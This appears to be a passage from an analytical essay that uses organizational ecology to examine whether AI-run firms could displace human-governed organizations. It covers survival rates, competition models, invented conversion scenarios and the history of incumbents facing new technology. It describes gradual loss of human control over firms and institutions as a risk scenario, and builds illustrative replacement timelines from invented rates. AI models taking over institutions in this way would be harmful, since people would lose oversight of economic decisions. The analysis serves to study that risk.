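If mergers and acquisitions account for 45.1% of a hazard of 0.058, excluding them leaves a hazard of about 0.032 and raises the half-life from 12 years to nearly 22. Counting only bankruptcy and liquidation would raise it to about 150 years. That is certainly too long, because some of the unlisted and unexplained companies must have failed, and some of the acquired ones would have failed if nobody had bought them.

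*Startups and Stanford University* (2017) shows the same problem among young firms. About a third of the start-ups it covers had ceased activity, and other companies had bought a quarter. Counting acquisitions as exits would therefore put the share that had gone at well over half, even though being bought is often a founder's goal.

Acquisitions are still worth counting, because the acquired company no longer makes its own decisions. But an acquisition ends human control only if the buyer is AI-run, in which case people may lose control of a healthy business. A study of displacement would therefore need to record who bought each company, which ordinary exit data do not include.

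Official business figures track establishments, meaning single places of business, so a chain that shuts one branch adds a death even if the company is thriving. They also define births and deaths by employment. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026), a birth requires at least one employee, and a death is four quarters in a row without any.

An AI-run company with no human employees would therefore never appear in these figures. An established firm that dismissed all its staff and let AI run the business would appear as a death, though it was still trading and perhaps more profitable. Other statistics count firms without employees, but there were 29.8 million of them in the United States in 2022, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy. Most were self-employed people, and a few thousand AI-run companies would be very hard to find among them.

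### Public agencies

Markets do not close government agencies, and political scientists long thought that agencies almost never closed. Herbert Kaufman tested this in 1976 by comparing the agencies inside American federal departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Of the 175 agencies that existed in 1923, 27 (about 15%) were gone by 1973. If an agency's chance of closing were the same every year, half of the original agencies would be gone after roughly 200 years.

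Lewis objected in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) that Kaufman's method was bound to make agencies look durable. An agency founded in 1930 and abolished in 1950 didn't exist in either of the two years he compared, so he never counted it. Kaufman also left out agencies outside the departments, which may be more vulnerable.

Lewis instead used the official government manual to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 of them had ended by the close of 1997. That is 59%, although his article gives 62%. The agencies had existed for a combined total of about 6,550 years, so the average hazard was about 0.038 per year and the half-life was about 18 years. This half-life is much closer to the 12 years that the same method gives for listed companies than to Kaufman's 200 years.

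Lewis's and Kaufman's results differ partly because Kaufman began with agencies that had already survived to 1923, while Lewis began with new ones. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) found that an agency's risk of abolition rises until about five years after it is set up and then declines, much like the liability of adolescence among firms.

Governments close agencies mostly for political reasons. In Lewis's analysis, an agency's risk of termination was about 67% higher when the president came from a different party than the president under whom it was created. The risk was about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the presidency, and roughly two and a half times as high in wartime. Agencies that Congress had created by law were about half as likely to end as those created by executive order. These factors have little to do with an agency's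 cost or speed. Somebody in power would have to decide to replace a human-governed agency with a cheaper AI-run one, which could not drive it out by attracting its customers.

Lewis's count also has a problem similar to the one that mergers cause in counts of company failures. He treated an agency as terminated if it had lost its name, its place in the government and part of its role, even if its staff carried on elsewhere. Governments often abolish agencies but seldom give up the agencies' powers. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created a Surface Transportation Board to do the remaining work. That year it also ended the National Biological Service as a separate agency, but most of the staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey. The Bureau of Mines was less typical, because it lost its staff and most of its functions.

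### States and universities

States last longer still. Tanisha Fazal, a political scientist, counted a state as dead when it formally lost control of its foreign policy to another state. Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, a set of study notes on her 2004 article, reports that she found 50 deaths, 35 of them violent, among 202 states since 1816. Buffer states, which lie between two rival powers, were about 2.4 times as likely as others to die violently. Military power and alliances made little measurable difference, so the surviving states were not necessarily the strongest or the best managed.

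After 1945, a state's risk of violent death fell to about 6% of its earlier level. In *State Death*, Fazal credits a US-backed norm against conquest, and warns that conquest could return if American power or preferences changed. Her later essay *The Return of Conquest?* calls Russia's invasion of Ukraine the most serious test of the norm since the Second World War.

Universities have a reputation for lasting even longer. Clark Kerr, a former president of the University of California, counted about 85 Western institutions that dated from before 1520 and still existed in recognizable form, about 70 of them universities. His count has the same weakness as Kaufman's study, because a list of survivors leaves out every university that closed. Revolutionary France abolished all its universities in 1793. Without a list of everything founded before 1520, nobody can turn Kerr's count into a hazard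 rate.

Universities are this durable partly because many own land and endowments, hold charters, and award degrees that employers and governments recognize. They can also replace nearly everything they teach without closing. A university that trained priests and lawyers in the Middle Ages may now also teach computer science.

### Survival without influence

A firm that stops doing anything useful runs out of money, but a state, parliament or university can survive much longer because it depends on law, recognition or inherited wealth instead of sales. Kerr's list of survivors included Iceland's parliament, which had lost most of its power to make laws under foreign kings and served mainly as a court before the Danish crown abolished it in 1800. The crown restored it in the 1840s.

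States can keep their legal status in much the same way. Spruyt (2017) observes that many states that emerged from decolonization lack key features of sovereignty, even though other states recognize them. Somalia remained a recognized state when its government collapsed in 1991. It would not count as dead by Fazal's definition, since no other state took over its foreign policy. Lemke, in *How States Die*, counts it as dead because he considers whether the political bodies that make up a state still function. The definition also affects the conclusions. In a review of Lemke's book, the Oslo peace research institute PRIO notes that after 1945 death rates seem to have fallen less for sovereign states than for other groups that control territory.

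An institution's survival is a poor measure of human influence over it, whether it is a public body or a firm that has converted to AI management. A finance ministry could keep its minister, building and budget for decades after AI systems began setting its policies. To measure influence, researchers would need to track particular decisions, such as setting a tax rate or approving a loan, and record who or what made them.

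### Failure rates and competition from AI

Many firms fail in normal times, so a large number of failures is not evidence that AI-run competitors are displacing them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 310,000 business deaths in the second quarter of 2025, out of more than nine million businesses, and 323,000 births in the first quarter of 2026. About 300,000 closures in a quarter is normal. Evidence of displacement would have to show more failures than usual among businesses of the same age, size and industry, and preferably more where AI-run competitors were active. That evidence would also arrive late, because the Bureau waits three further quarters to make sure that a closure is permanent. Its October 2026 release includes no deaths after June 2025.

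AI-run firms could replace most human-governed firms even if the failure rate of human-governed firms did not rise. Suppose that human-governed firms have a half-life of ten years, roughly that of listed companies, and that from now on an AI-run firm replaces each one that disappears. If the AI-run firms lasted, half of all firms would be AI-run after ten years and three quarters after twenty. Among businesses of all kinds, the AI-run share of jobs and output would probably grow more slowly than the AI-run share of firms, because so many jobs are in old businesses, which are less likely to disappear. In the United States, the share of jobs in businesses at least 21 years old rose from 49% in 2015 to 57% in 2025, according to Grimoldby.

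New AI-run firms will probably also fail often, simply because they are new. At the average American rate, about 22 of every 100 would close in the first year and about half within five years. Neither a string of bankruptcies nor one firm's survival for a year would therefore be good evidence of whether AI can run a business. A better test would compare AI-run firms with human-governed firms that started at the same time, in the same trade, with similar money.

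AI management might remove part of the liability of newness. A new AI-run firm could start with routines that an identical system had already tested elsewhere, much as a new branch of a chain does, though it would still have to win over wary lenders and customers. Copying also creates a risk that many firms will fail together, which ordinary survival figures do not capture. Statistical estimates like the one Daepp and colleagues used treat each firm's failure as independent, a reasonable approximation for thousands of firms with different managers. But a thousand firms run by copies of one AI model could share a flaw and all fail in the same week after surviving for years.

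## How one kind of organization replaces another

When a bakery closes, another bakery often takes over the premises, so a town can lose many businesses without changing the kinds of business it has. One form of organization replaces another only if it gains organizations or customers faster. Organizational ecologists have one model of how a single form grows from a few organizations to many, and another of how two forms compete for the same resources. Neither model includes firms that switch forms, although switching could be the fastest way for AI-run organizations to spread.

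### Legitimacy and crowding

The main model of how an organizational form grows is density dependence, where density means the number of organizations in a population. A form becomes more legitimate as its numbers grow, meaning that people take it for granted as the normal way to do something, as they do universities for research and advanced teaching. A form can be legal and still lack this kind of legitimacy. Each new organization makes the form more familiar, but the effect shrinks as numbers grow, so the tenth car maker probably did more to persuade banks and buyers than the three-hundredth.

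More organizations also bring more competition, which grows faster than their number. Ten organizations make 45 possible pairs of rivals, and a hundred make 4,950. While a form is rare, the gain in legitimacy outweighs the extra competition, so founding rates rise and failure rates fall. Both trends reverse once the form is common, because the extra competition then outweighs the gain in legitimacy.

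In 1990, Singh and Lumsden judged the evidence on foundings to be strong. In 1996, Carroll reported that the overwhelming majority of tests supported the predictions for both foundings and failures, and that most exceptions came from studies that left out a population's early years.

If AI-run organizations follow this pattern, they will spread slowly at first even if they are already better at the work, so a slow start would be poor evidence of how widely they could eventually spread. Legitimacy also seems to cross borders more easily than competition does. European car makers benefited as cars became familiar in neighbouring countries, but they competed mainly with producers at home. AI-run firms might have an easier start in one country because people had got used to them in another. The model assumes that every new organization adds to the legitimacy of its form, but a few AI-run firms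 that cheated their customers might reduce it.

### A century and a half of labour unions

Hannan and Freeman (1987), in *The Ecology of Organizational Founding*, fitted the model to national labour unions in the United States from 1836 to 1985, a period in which workers founded 479 of them. The number in existence stayed near zero until the Civil War era, grew very fast between about 1881 and 1905, and peaked at 211 in 1954. In their model, the rate at which new unions appear is

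λ(N) = A × N^α × exp(βN²)

where N is the number of existing unions and A stands for everything else, such as immigration and the number of foundings in the previous year. A positive α makes the rate rise while unions are few, and a negative β pulls it down when they are many. The estimates were α = 0.423 and β = −0.000021. The rate is highest where N = √(−α/2β), which is about 100 unions. The table shows the rates that these estimates imply if everything else stays the same.

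| Unions already in existence | Founding rate, compared with one existing union |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 5.7 |
| 211 (the historical peak) | 3.8 |
| 340 | 1.0 |

Hannan and Freeman took the last row as a sign that the country's carrying capacity, the number of unions it could sustain, was about 340. This is a loose estimate, because the formula doesn't stop growth at 340 and the actual number of unions was never close to that. The level at which a population stabilizes also depends on how many organizations disappear, and over the period 203 unions disbanded and 270 merged or joined other unions.

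A count of organizations can be a poor guide to their importance. The number of unions levelled off about 40 years before their total membership began to grow explosively, and one union, the International Association of Siderographers, which represented skilled printers of currency and stock certificates, never had more than 300 members. Similarly, a handful of AI-run companies could handle most of an economy's trade, or thousands could handle almost none.

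The model has two weaknesses. It infers legitimacy from the shape of the curve instead of measuring it, so some other change that helped the early unions could have produced the same rise. It also fails to explain steep declines. The number of American car makers fell from almost 350 around 1910 to fewer than 50 in 1945, but in simulations density dependence produces growth and then a plateau, not a collapse. Ecologists tried to fix this by adding that organizations founded in crowded years remain more likely to fail throughout their lives. Many studies have confirmed that effect, but Carroll notes that it is rarely strong enough to cause such a decline. The theory therefore explains the rise of a new form better than the fall of an old one, and the argument about AI predicts both.

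### When two forms can share a market

For competition between forms, Hannan and Freeman turned in their 1977 paper to the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use for species that depend on the same food. If X₁ is the number of human-governed firms in a market and X₂ the number of AI-run firms, the equations are

dX₁/dt = r₁X₁(k₁ − X₁ − α₁₂X₂)/k₁

dX₂/dt = r₂X₂(k₂ − X₂ − α₂₁X₁)/k₂

The growth rate, r, is how fast a form multiplies while it is rare and has no competitors. The carrying capacity, k, is how many firms of that form the market could support if the other form were absent. The overlap, α₁₂, is how much room each AI-run firm takes from human-governed firms. It is 0 if the two forms depend on entirely different customers, and 1 if an AI-run firm takes as much room as another human-governed firm would. Similarly, α₂₁ is how much room each human-governed firm takes from AI-run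 firms.

In a market already full of human-governed firms, a few AI-run firms can gain a foothold if k₂ is greater than α₂₁k₁. In a market full of AI-run firms, a few human-governed firms can survive if k₁ is greater than α₁₂k₂. The two forms coexist if both conditions are true. If only one is true, the form that meets its condition drives out the other. If neither is true, each form can keep the other out, and the winner depends mostly on which had more firms at the start.

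Suppose a market could support 1,000 human-governed firms or 1,200 AI-run ones, and that the overlap is the same in both directions.

| Overlap | Human-governed firms in the long run | AI-run firms in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 0.5 | 533 | 933 |
| 0.8 | 111 | 1,111 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1,200 |

Human-governed firms disappear once the overlap passes 0.83 (1,000 divided by 1,200). If the overlap were complete, even a tiny difference in carrying capacity would eliminate one form. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion.

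The conditions for coexistence do not depend on growth rates. Being able to copy a firm quickly would help AI-run firms fill their part of the market sooner, but it would not remove human-governed firms that had enough customers of their own. Kulveit and colleagues in effect assume a high overlap in customers when they predict displacement, which is plausible for payment processing but much less so for funerals.

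The 1977 paper gave no data to support its equations, but the study of unions partly tests them. Craft unions recruit workers by occupation, while industrial unions recruit everyone at a workplace. Hannan and Freeman estimated that with 50 industrial unions in existence, workers founded craft unions at about 29% of the rate they would have with none. The number of craft unions had no detectable effect on the founding of industrial unions.

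Industrial unions surged only once, in the 1930s, so something else that changed at the time could have caused this effect. Craft unions also didn't disappear. Their number peaked at 156 in 1953 and declined only slightly afterwards, while there were never more than 52 industrial unions. Still, the result suggests that a new form of organization may do much of its damage by discouraging people from founding organizations of the old kind. If AI-run firms had this effect on human-governed ones, it would not show up in statistics on business failure.

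### The Red Queen

The competition equations assume that all firms of one form are equally strong and never improve. The sociologist William Barnett's Red Queen theory drops both assumptions. It is named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she has to run as fast as she can just to stay where she is. Suppose a bank loses customers to a rival that stays open later. It finds a way to approve loans faster and wins customers back, so the rival has to improve in turn. Weaker banks fail along the way. After twenty years, neither may be any further ahead of the other, but both would be hard for a newcomer to beat.

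Barnett and his co-authors tested this on retail banks in Illinois. Banks that had recently been through competition were less likely to fail. Experience from the more distant past made failure more likely. They called this a competency trap, because a bank may have become good at things that no longer matter. Banks also suffered if they had faced many different generations of rivals, perhaps because what works against one may not work against another. A study of the thousands of banks that operated in the state between 1900 and 1993 found that this kind of competition led some banks to grow quickly and put strong pressure on their rivals. It also made entry harder for new banks.

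In *The Red Queen among Organizations*, Barnett argues that the strength firms gain by surviving competition helps them only in the conditions where they earned it, although their managers may expect it to help elsewhere. Established human-governed firms should therefore be easier to displace where AI changes what customers pay for than where customers keep wanting what they want now. For example, if a law firm has spent thirty years learning to beat other firms on the reputation of its partners, that experience will not help much once clients start to choose whoever answers within a minute.

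Competition would strengthen AI-run firms too. If copies of one system shared what each had learned, they might improve faster than firms that learn separately. But an AI-run firm whose investors covered all its losses would learn little, because it would never have to respond to a rival.

Firms can also survive without being strong competitors. In a related model described by Carroll, Barnett assumes that firms compete more strongly as they age but less strongly as they grow, because large firms can keep weak activities going and often have institutional support. His estimates for American breweries and telephone companies fit this pattern. Large human-governed companies might therefore last a long time and still do little to keep AI-run rivals out.

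### How long replacement might take

A simple calculation gives a sense of the timing. It is an illustration and not a forecast, because all of its rates are invented. Let x be the AI-run share of output, and let s be the difference between the annual growth rates of AI-run and human-governed output. Then

dx/dt = s·x(1 − x)

The AI-run share of output, x, grows slowly at first because there are few AI-run firms to expand, and slowly at the end because there are few customers left to win. The ratio of AI-run to human-governed output, x/(1 − x), grows exponentially at rate s. This ratio is 1/99 when x is 1% and 1 when x is 50%, so getting from 1% to 50% takes ln(99)/s years, or about 4.6/s. That is about 92 years if s is 0.05, 23 years if s is 0.20, and 9 years if s is 0.50.

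Now suppose that conversion also moves a fraction c of the remaining human-governed output to AI management each year. The equation becomes

dx/dt = s·x(1 − x) + c(1 − x)

and the time from 1% to 50% becomes

T = ln[0.99(s + 2c)/(0.01s + c)] / (s + c)

With s = 0.20 and c = 0.05, the time falls from 23 years to about 7. Conversion shortens it so much because it does not depend on how many AI-run firms already exist. When the AI-run share is 1%, competition adds only about 0.2 percentage points a year in this example, while conversion adds almost 5. Competition adds more than conversion only after the share passes 25%.

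| Growth advantage, s | No conversion | 1% converts each year | 5% converts each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 68 years | 14 years |
| 0.05 | 92 years | 31 years | 11 years |
| 0.20 | 23 years | 14 years | 7 years |
| 0.50 | 9 years | 7 years | 4 years |

Conversion at 5% a year would bring AI-run firms to half of output in 14 years, even if they had no growth advantage. A growth advantage of 0.20 without conversion would take longer. Conversion can therefore matter more than the failure of incumbents.

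A conversion rate of 5% may be too high. About 5.8% of listed companies disappear each year, so a 5% rate would mean that a firm is almost as likely to hand its main decisions to AI as a listed company is to disappear. Structural inertia theory would predict a much lower rate. But even a rate of 1% shortens the 92-year case to 31 years.

The conversion term could also represent ordinary business turnover, in which human-governed firms close and AI-run firms take their places, because the arithmetic is the same. Organizational ecologists might not distinguish the two. *Organizational Ecology* (Carroll, 1984) lists radical transformation alongside closure and merger as a way for selection to eliminate a type of organization, so a firm's conversion would count as a death.

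### Relaxing the assumptions

The calculation assumes that the advantage of AI-run firms stays constant, but density dependence suggests that it would start small and grow as people became used to these firms. Suppose s is 0.05 for ten years and then rises to 0.50. The AI-run share after those ten years is only 1.6%, and it would reach half in about eight more years, rather than the 82 projected from the earlier trend.

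AI-run firms might start at a disadvantage, for example if lenders and customers avoided them until they held a tenth of the market. Competition alone would then shrink their share, but they could still reach a tenth if enough human-governed firms converted to being AI-run. If the output of AI-run firms grew 5 percentage points a year more slowly than that of human-governed firms, but 1% of human-governed output converted each year, the AI-run share would rise from 1% to 10% in about 14 years.

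The calculation also treats the economy as a single market. If the economy were instead divided into two equal halves, with s = 0.50 in one, s = 0.05 in the other, and no conversion, the AI-run share of the whole would reach 50% after about 17 years, as it would in a single market with the average advantage. By year 33, the single market would reach 99%, but the divided economy would be at about 53%, because AI-run firms would have taken over one half and barely entered the other. Rapid growth in the first industries to change would therefore be weak evidence about growth in the rest.

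The last assumption is that governments do nothing. Suppose instead that once AI-run firms hold a tenth of output, new rules reduce their advantage from 0.20 to 0.05. Without conversion, they need 56 years to reach half of output instead of 23. With conversion at 5% a year, they need about 11 years instead of 7. Rules that only protected human-governed firms from AI-run competitors would therefore delay that point by 33 years without conversion, but by less than four years with it.

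### Rules that change which firms win

Governments can slow competition down, and their rules also help determine which firms have an advantage. Prohibition is an extreme example. Between 1920 and 1933, American law banned the production and sale of alcohol, so skill at brewing beer stopped being an advantage.

Rules of this kind are one reason to think of selection as working at several levels. Departments compete within a firm, firms compete within a country, and countries compete with each other, and a practice may succeed at one level while failing at another. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies this idea to organizations that use AI, with the help of the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

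w̄·Δπ̄ = Cov_g(w^g, π^g) + E_g[Cov_i(w_i^g, π_i^g)]

Here w is growth and π is a trait. Harré uses performance as the trait, but the trait could also be whether people make a firm's main decisions. The left side is the average growth factor times the change in how common the trait is. The first term on the right is positive if groups with more of the trait grow faster. The second is positive if, within a typical group, members with the trait grow faster than members without it.

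In an invented example, two countries have 100 firms each.

| | Human-governed firms | AI-run firms |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80, growing to 96 | 20, growing to 26 |
| Country B | 20, falling to 16 | 80, falling to 72 |

AI-run firms do better than human-governed firms in both countries. Yet the human-governed share of all firms rose from 50% to 53%, because country A, where most firms are human-governed, grew while country B shrank. Country B may have shrunk because many of its AI-run firms shared a flaw. In the equation, the difference between the countries contributes +0.051 and the competition within them contributes −0.016. The sum, 0.035, equals the average growth factor of 1.05 times the rise in the human-governed share.

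If country B had prospered instead, both terms would have worked against human-governed firms, which is roughly what Kulveit and colleagues expect. Selection between countries could therefore protect human-governed firms or speed up their decline. The outcome depends on whether economies full of AI-run firms turn out to be richer and more stable, and no such economy exists yet.

A country's rules can change which kind of organization wins there. Suppose a country requires AI-run firms to insure against their own errors, and the cost cuts their growth from 30% to 15%. Human-governed firms, which grow by 20%, now have the advantage, even though no firm has become better or worse at its work.

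A rule can also transform a population of organizations without competition. The number of school districts in the United States fell from 127,108 in 1930 to 15,174 in 1974, which Carroll attributes to consolidation.

Legal protection may do less to spread a new kind of organization than people think. Hannan and Freeman found that workers founded industrial unions at about the same rate in the two decades after the Wagner Act of 1935 as before it, though the Act protected union organizing and labour historians often credit it with speeding the spread of these unions. With only 96 foundings to analyse, they could have missed a moderate effect, and the Act may have helped existing unions grow. Economic conditions had a clearer effect, with the founding rate about 50% higher in depression years.

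Selection also works inside firms, and Harré extends the Price equation with separate terms for a firm's people and its AI systems. An AI system might spread through a company because the departments that use it meet their targets, even if the company as a whole does worse. Normally that company would lose business to better-run rivals, which would limit the damage. But if most of its rivals had adopted the same system, customers might have no better-run company to turn to.

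One country's rules have a similar limit. Country A's insurance requirement protects its human-governed firms only as long as uninsured AI-run firms in country B cannot sell to the same customers.

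## How incumbents responded to earlier technologies and are responding to AI

How incumbents respond to a new technology matters a lot, because conversion could spread AI management faster than competition alone. Management scholars have studied these responses for decades, mostly in manufacturing. They have good explanations of why established companies fail, and fairly good evidence that many survive.

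### Why new technology defeats some incumbents

Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson studied cement makers, airlines and minicomputer makers, and argued in 1986 that the outcome depends on what a new technology does to the skills a firm already has. Established firms usually introduced the breakthroughs that built on existing skills, while new firms usually introduced the "competence-destroying" ones, which made existing skills obsolete. For example, a maker of mechanical cash registers has little use for its knowledge of gears once registers become electronic.

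But established firms have also failed when they understood the technology. Xerox invented the core technology of plain-paper copying, yet when competitors introduced small copiers in the mid-1970s, it took almost eight years to produce a competitive one and lost half its market share. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) explains such cases by distinguishing knowledge of a product's parts from knowledge of how the parts work together.

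One of their examples is a company that makes large ceiling fans. If customers switched to central air conditioning, the company would know at once that it needed new engineers. A portable fan has much the same blade, motor and controls, so the company might think it already knew how to make one. But the motor now sits in the room beside the blade, and its size affects the fan's weight and airflow in ways that did not matter on the ceiling.

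Firms miss such changes because they organize themselves around a standard design once their industry has settled on one. They set up a department for each part, and their knowledge of how the parts fit together ends up in habits, such as who meets whom, which reports people read, and which fix an engineer tries first. These habits save effort while the design is stable. When it changes, the motor and blade departments keep meeting every week and may be discussing the wrong things.

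Henderson and Clark tested the idea on photolithographic aligners, the machines that transfer circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. They collected costs and sales for every product development project in the industry between 1962 and 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. The basic technologies barely changed, but the links between components changed four times. The table shows the leading firm in each generation of machines and its share of the next generation's sales.

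| Generation | Leader and its share of sales | The same firm's share of the next generation |
|---|---|---|
| Contact aligners | Cobilt, 44% | none recorded |
| Proximity aligners | Canon, 67% | 21% |
| Scanners | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | 10% |
| First steppers | GCA, 55% | 12% |
| Second steppers | Nikon, 70% | (data end in 1986) |

In nearly every case, the old leader had invested heavily in the next generation. Kasper Instruments, which supplied about half the market for contact aligners in 1973, released a machine with the new proximity feature that year, before Canon's became popular. But Kasper had only slightly modified a mechanism that needed to be far more precise for the new feature. When customers complained, Kasper blamed errors in the customers' processing, which had usually been the cause of problems with its older machines. Its engineers later examined Canon's aligner and concluded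 that it was a copy of theirs. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

Kasper also had manufacturing problems and several rapid changes of top management, so its habits were only part of the reason it failed. Henderson and Clark picked this industry partly because several of its incumbents had run into trouble. Their study is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but it doesn't show how common it is.

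They suggested that the same thing might happen to whole firms, since marketing, finance and manufacturing also depend on settled channels. This seems the most likely way for AI to take an established company by surprise. An insurer could buy excellent software for every step of handling a claim and still keep the sequence of steps, the approvals and the meetings that suited human clerks. A rival that had designed its process around AI might settle claims much faster with the same software. The insurer's managers might then see that the rival's software was the same as theirs and conclude that they had nothing to worry about.

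Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, proposed a third explanation, based mainly on computer disk drives in the 1970s and 1980s. New, smaller drives held less data, so the established makers' best customers did not want them. Start-ups sold them to makers of smaller computers, then improved them until they were good enough for everyone else. According to *The Incumbent's Curse?* (Chandy and Tellis, 2000), Christensen found that an outsider introduced every change of drive size, and that each change brought down the previously dominant firm. Managers who fail in this way listen to their customers and invest where profits are highest, as good managers should. An AI-run accounting firm might likewise begin with market stallholders who have never been able to afford an accountant, and established firms would see no reason to compete for them.

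### Spending money without changing habits

A company may see the threat from a new technology, spend heavily on responding to it and still fail. Clark Gilbert's 2005 field study of how newspapers responded to the internet distinguished two kinds of inertia. ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary* summarizes them as resource rigidity, a failure to change what an organization invests in, and routine rigidity, a failure to change the processes that use the investment.

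Gilbert found that publishers who believed the internet might destroy them put money into it, but also became more rigid in their routines. They tightened central control, experimented less and built websites that looked much like the printed paper. Newspapers changed their routines more easily when they ran the online business as a separate unit and brought in outsiders, who were more likely to see an opportunity. Gilbert studied a small number of cases in one industry, and the ESCP researchers set out to replicate and extend the study because they thought it had limitations.

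Photography companies had similar trouble. *Complementary Assets as Pipes and Prisms* (Wu, Wan and Levinthal, 2013) reports that Polaroid was spending 42% of its research budget on digital imaging by 1989. Polaroid went bankrupt in 2001. Kodak invented the first digital camera in 1975, and by the early 1990s 40 to 50% of its patents were in digital technology. It filed for bankruptcy protection in January 2012. Both companies failed despite investing heavily in the new technology, so a large AI budget would be poor evidence that an incumbent is adapting.

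### How complementary assets protect incumbents

Other incumbents did poor work with a new technology and survived anyway. *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction* (Tripsas, 1997) studies the makers of typesetting machines, which arrange text for printing, from 1886 to 1990. The industry went through three radical technological changes in that period. Study Smart's *Tripsas (1997): Unraveling the process of creative destruction*, student notes on the paper, dates them to 1949, 1965 and 1976, as typesetting moved from cast metal to photography, then to digital screens and then to lasers. Each change required new skills, so by Tushman and Anderson's argument the incumbents should have been in serious trouble.

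The incumbents invested at least as much as the newcomers, as Gilbert's theory would predict for firms that feel threatened, but their machines were significantly slower in all three generations. Yet newcomers displaced the incumbents in only one of the three.

Tripsas attributes this to the incumbents' specialized complementary assets, the things other than the core technology that a firm needs to earn money from it. The most important was a library of typefaces. A printer who wanted a familiar typeface had a reason to buy from the company that owned it, even if another company's machine ran faster. Among the other assets, skill at manufacturing one generation of machines did not help with later ones, and the sales and service network mattered less once ordinary offices began to buy typesetters.

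This is strong evidence that incumbents can survive a new technology without mastering it. But it comes from one industry, whose incumbents were partly lucky that typefaces kept their value through such large technical changes. An established firm today can't be sure which of its assets will keep their value.

Complementary assets can also lead a firm towards the wrong version of a new technology. In the 1950s, National Cash Register (NCR) bought one of the first computer companies, hoping its large sales force could sell computers. The computers used binary arithmetic, and an engineer later recalled that "when you talked about a binary machine, you scared our salesmen". Under pressure from NCR's headquarters, the computer company designed a decimal machine. Kodak developed a system in which customers took pictures on film and a photo shop scanned them onto a disc, so that its film factories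 and relationships with photo shops remained useful.

Wu and colleagues built a mathematical model in which a firm chooses between a less promising technology that preserves the value of its complementary assets and a more promising one that reduces it. A newcomer has no such assets to protect, so it takes the more promising technology. An incumbent can rationally choose the less promising one because that technology lets it make full use of the assets it already has. Companies that look foolish in hindsight may therefore have made a reasonable choice that turned out badly. A bank with hundreds of branches might prefer AI that helps branch staff over AI that makes branches unnecessary.

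### What happens across many industries

All these studies concern particular industries, often chosen because something dramatic happened there. Chandy and Tellis complained that the belief in an "incumbent's curse" rested on anecdotes and on case studies of very specialized products. They therefore looked at who had introduced radical innovations in consumer durables and office products (93 innovations in the working paper version). They counted an innovation as radical if it used a substantially different core technology and gave customers substantially greater benefits than earlier products, and a firm as an incumbent if it had sold the previous generation of product.

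There is good reason to expect incumbents to hold back from new technology. A film company that sells a digital camera loses future film sales, while an electronics company has none to lose. But incumbents know the customers, have a name that makes people less nervous about an unfamiliar product, and can get it into shops. They can also afford to wait for a product to take off, while a small firm may run out of money first. This took an average of 17.7 years for products that appeared before the Second World War and 5.8 years for those that appeared after it.

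Chandy and Tellis found that outsiders introduced most of the older innovations, while incumbents introduced most of those that appeared after World War II. This suggests large companies with research laboratories became better at introducing innovations. But the study counts which companies introduced a product first, not which ones survived its arrival. Kodak pioneered a technology and still lost the market, while typesetter makers usually kept their customers despite building slower machines than their new rivals.

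More recent work by J.P. Eggers and Aseem Kaul reached a similar conclusion. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Succeed with Radical Innovation*, they found that incumbents were more likely than smaller firms to pursue new technological opportunities, and more likely to succeed.

Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh challenged Christensen most directly in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015). They took 77 cases that Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor had used as examples and asked experts on each one what had happened. They consulted 79 experts, according to the magazine's follow-up, *Debating Disruptive Innovation*, and did not mention Christensen's theory until the end of each conversation. The table shows how many cases fitted each of the theory's four main elements.

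| Element of the theory | Cases that fitted, out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 |
| Incumbents were able to respond but failed to | 47 |
| Incumbents floundered as a result | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

The second element did worst. When asked whether surgeons had improved their work beyond what patients needed, a doctor asked whether that meant "too little risk of death?" Many incumbents had also been unable to respond, whatever their managers thought. Sawmills had no particular ability to make plastics, and a national post office lacked the skills to compete with AOL in email.

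Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) objects that this is a very literal reading of Christensen. The objection has some merit, because a theory can be useful even if few cases match every part of it. The experts' judgements could also be wrong in individual cases. But the last of the four elements, that incumbents flounder, matters most for competition from AI, and it doesn't depend on how literally the others are read. Incumbents did not flounder in 29 of the 77 cases. Some kept their customers while the newcomer found different ones, and others used the new technology to support what they already did. Christensen and Raynor had picked the 77 cases to illustrate disruption, so incumbents probably fared better than this when they typically faced new technology.

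Christensen's own forecasts show how hard such outcomes are to predict. He and Joseph Bower warned that disk drive companies were repeating an old mistake by neglecting 1.8-inch drives. When a marketing executive at Conner Peripherals publicly disagreed, they replied that he was making the error they had described. The executive was right, and by 2015 larger drives dominated the industry and nobody made 1.8-inch ones.

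### Forty years to electrify the factory

Firms may need decades to reorganize around a new technology, even when it is plainly better. The economist Paul David described the best-known example, factory electrification, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half only around 1920, and the large productivity gains came in the next decade.

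In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to each machine. Owners built factories with several floors to keep the shafts short, and put machines wherever the power could reach them. Many of the first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with electric motors but kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but left the building and the order of work unchanged.

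The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Engineers could then arrange machines in the order materials passed through them, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine for repair without stopping the others. But to get these benefits, owners had to redesign their factories, and often build new ones. David estimated that the spread of these motors could account for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

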